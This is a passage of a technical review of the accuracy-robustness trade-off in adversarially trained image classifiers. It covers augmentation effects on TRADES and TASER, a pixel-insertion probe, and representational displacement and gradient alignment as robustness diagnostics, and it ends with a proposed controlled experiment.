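For plain TRADES, crops and flips raised clean accuracy by 6.9 points and robust accuracy by 12.4. Random crops shift the picture, so training on shifted pictures did not conflict with training for robustness here. The result fits the data-shortage view, but also the sensitivity explanation, because the network may have become more stable under shifts. All these accuracies are low for a ResNet-18, and a stronger baseline might gain less.

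TASER raised robust accuracy by 7.4 points without augmentation, but with crops and flips it lowered robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 12.2. Kozyra and Reinert suspect that the score was wrong for augmented pictures because it came from a fixed diffusion model that they had not adapted to those pictures. In their experiments without adversarial training, they computed the penalty on the unaugmented picture, and TASER raised clean CIFAR-10 accuracy from 89.3% to 92.2% even though the main loss used crops and flips. This result supports their suspicion, although the network and the score model also differed. A wrong score less convincingly explains the 6.9-point loss with flips alone, since a mirrored photograph is usually as realistic as the original.

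The reversal suggests that gains in clean accuracy from other methods tested without crops and flips, such as TART, might also shrink or reverse under the usual training set-up.

### Fragility in inserted pixels

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, looked for the directions in which a network is fragile. They inserted rows and columns of constant-valued pixels, which carry no information, between the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-18 on the enlarged images without adversarial training. Clean accuracy rose from 90.5% to 95.6%, but accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was zero. When they reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack, accuracy rose to 86.3%.

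Bai and colleagues conclude that the network gained accuracy by becoming extremely sensitive to the inserted pixels. The reset does show that the attacks needed those pixels to succeed. The pixels are the same in every picture, so they carry no information about the class. This sensitivity, like Crawford and colleagues' adversarial bugs, therefore does not come from a predictive feature.

The link to the accuracy gain is much weaker. The ordinary network's accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.01%, so the enlarged pictures could not have cost it any meaningful robustness. Clean accuracy was also high when the reset failed. With wider or narrower spacing between the original pixels, the results for the same network were:

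| Enlargement | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, then reset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| 3 times | 95.6% | 83.4% |
| 4 times | 95.8% | 35.6% |
| 5 times | 95.6% | 86.3% |

Resolution may be a simpler explanation for the higher accuracy. The network's first layer moves across the picture in steps of two pixels, which discards more detail from a 32-pixel image than from an enlarged one. When Bai and colleagues increased the step to four pixels, clean accuracy was 93.3% with a twofold enlargement and 95.4% with a fourfold one, as this explanation would predict.

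The 86.3% is also not evidence that the network is secure, because the attacker did not account for the reset. An L∞ budget applies to each pixel separately, so altering the inserted pixels does not reduce the budget for the real ones. The attack also altered real pixels, but it optimized those changes to work together with the changes to the inserted ones. An attacker who knew about the reset would look for changes to the real pixels that work alone. A simpler ten-step attack left accuracy at 60.0% after the reset, well below the figure for AutoAttack. This suggests that neither attack came close to the worst case for the system with the reset.

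### Whether geometry tracks robustness

Measuring how far a representation moves helps test the explanations only if we know how that distance relates to accuracy and robustness. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* compares three undefended MNIST networks with 45 adversarially trained ones, which cover three kinds of attack, five budgets and three random seeds. Displacement is the average distance an attack moves a picture's representation, divided by the median distance between two clean pictures. It was computed after compressing the last hidden layer's 64 activations to three coordinates.

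At the largest budget (32/255 for the L∞ attacks), the networks trained with an attack labelled "L∞" looked the most robust against their own attack, which lowered their accuracy by 17 points. The fast gradient sign method lowered the accuracy of the networks trained on it by 33 points, and the L2 attack lowered the accuracy of those trained on it by 40. But averaged over all three attacks, the "L∞" networks had the largest displacement of the three groups, 0.233. No adversarially trained network had a larger displacement than the undefended ones under the same attack and budget.

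The disagreement comes largely from the unequal attacks. The "L∞" attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so usually only one pixel moves by the full budget. The fast gradient sign method has the same L∞ limit but moves every pixel as far as it can. At the largest budget, the average L2 length of the change was 0.64 for the "L∞" attack and 2.63 for the fast gradient sign method.

Under the stronger of these attacks, displacement and robustness give the same order:

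| Training | Accuracy under fast gradient sign attack | Displacement under the same attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 53.3% | 0.206 |
| "L∞" attack | 19.2% | 0.300 |
| Ordinary | 3.8% | 0.414 |

Training on the "L∞" attack achieved 55% of the reduction in displacement that fast gradient sign training did, but only 31% of the gain in accuracy. These proportions can differ because the distance a representation moves does not determine whether it crosses a class boundary.

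The networks were small and fully connected, trained on only 1,000 images, and every attack took a single step. Most of the adversarially trained networks were slightly more accurate on clean images than the undefended ones, whose accuracy was 89.3%. These results therefore provide little evidence about why larger budgets reduce clean accuracy.

Gradient alignment is an even less reliable guide to robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST at L∞ budgets of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and measured the cosine similarity between gradients at successive PGD steps, where 1 means the direction did not change.

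| Training budget | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy at 0.1 | PGD accuracy at 0.2 | Alignment at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% | 0.758 |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% | 0.198 |

Of the two adversarially trained networks, the one with much lower alignment had 60 points higher robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2, so robustness does not require a steady gradient direction. Durgule also found that the two networks had similar average losses under attack, and concludes that this measure does not separate strong robustness from weak. But the losses were recorded at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks are almost equally robust, so they should be similar.

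Neither study measured the response to shifts or rotations. Alignment describes how a gradient's direction changes, and displacement under attack describes the response to one chosen direction, so neither measure can replace separate measurements of sensitivity to noise and to augmentation.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would vary the training budget, the amount of data and the range of augmentation independently. Five L∞ budgets from 0 to 16/255, four training-set sizes and three levels of augmentation make 60 combinations. Training one network for each of three random seeds per combination would give 180 networks. The architecture and the rest of the training procedure would stay the same.

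Rendered pictures of objects, like those Speicher and colleagues used, would suit this better than CIFAR-10, because a renderer can supply almost any number of new pictures and researchers can control how much each object's position and angle vary in the clean test set. A final test on photographs would still be necessary.

Wei and colleagues found that robust overfitting is more severe at larger budgets and much less pronounced at 2/255. If every network trained for the same number of epochs, those with large budgets would be further past their peak robust accuracy, and the comparison would mix overfitting with the direct effect of the budget. Choosing each network's stopping point by its robust accuracy on held-out images would reduce this problem.

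For every network, researchers would measure clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, sensitivity to random noise (G) and sensitivity to shifts, rotations and colour changes (D), at both the output and the representation. They would separately measure the response to changes that turn one class into another. If D does not rise with the budget, the full version of the sensitivity claim is wrong. If the gap in clean accuracy closes as data grow, that supports the data-shortage view, while a gap that levels off would count against it as a complete explanation. People could also label a sample of the attacked images at each budget to find where the perturbation balls begin to include other classes.

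The causal test would then reduce D in the networks trained with a large budget to the level of an ordinary network. Plain augmentation may not be enough, since Engstrom and colleagues found that it gives relatively little robustness to rotations and shifts. A penalty on the distance between the network's outputs for a picture and its transformed copy would act on D directly. Engstrom and colleagues also found that gradient-based attacks do not reliably find the worst rotation or shift, so testing should search a grid of angles and positions. Researchers would adjust the training budget until accuracy under AutoAttack was the same as before the penalty.

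An ordinary network would need the same treatment as a control. Suppose the penalty raises clean accuracy from 95% to 95.5% in the ordinary network and from 84% to 88% in an adversarially trained one, with no change in the latter's robust accuracy. The gap would narrow from 11 points to 7.5, which would suggest that the extra sensitivity accounts for 3.5 points. DAJAT's results with Cutout suggest a second control, an equally strong penalty for an unrelated change such as a blanked-out patch. If that recovered the same 3.5 points, the gain would come from regularisation in general. If the original penalty lowered D to the ordinary level but the gap stayed at 11 points, the sensitivity would be a side effect of whatever lowers the accuracy.
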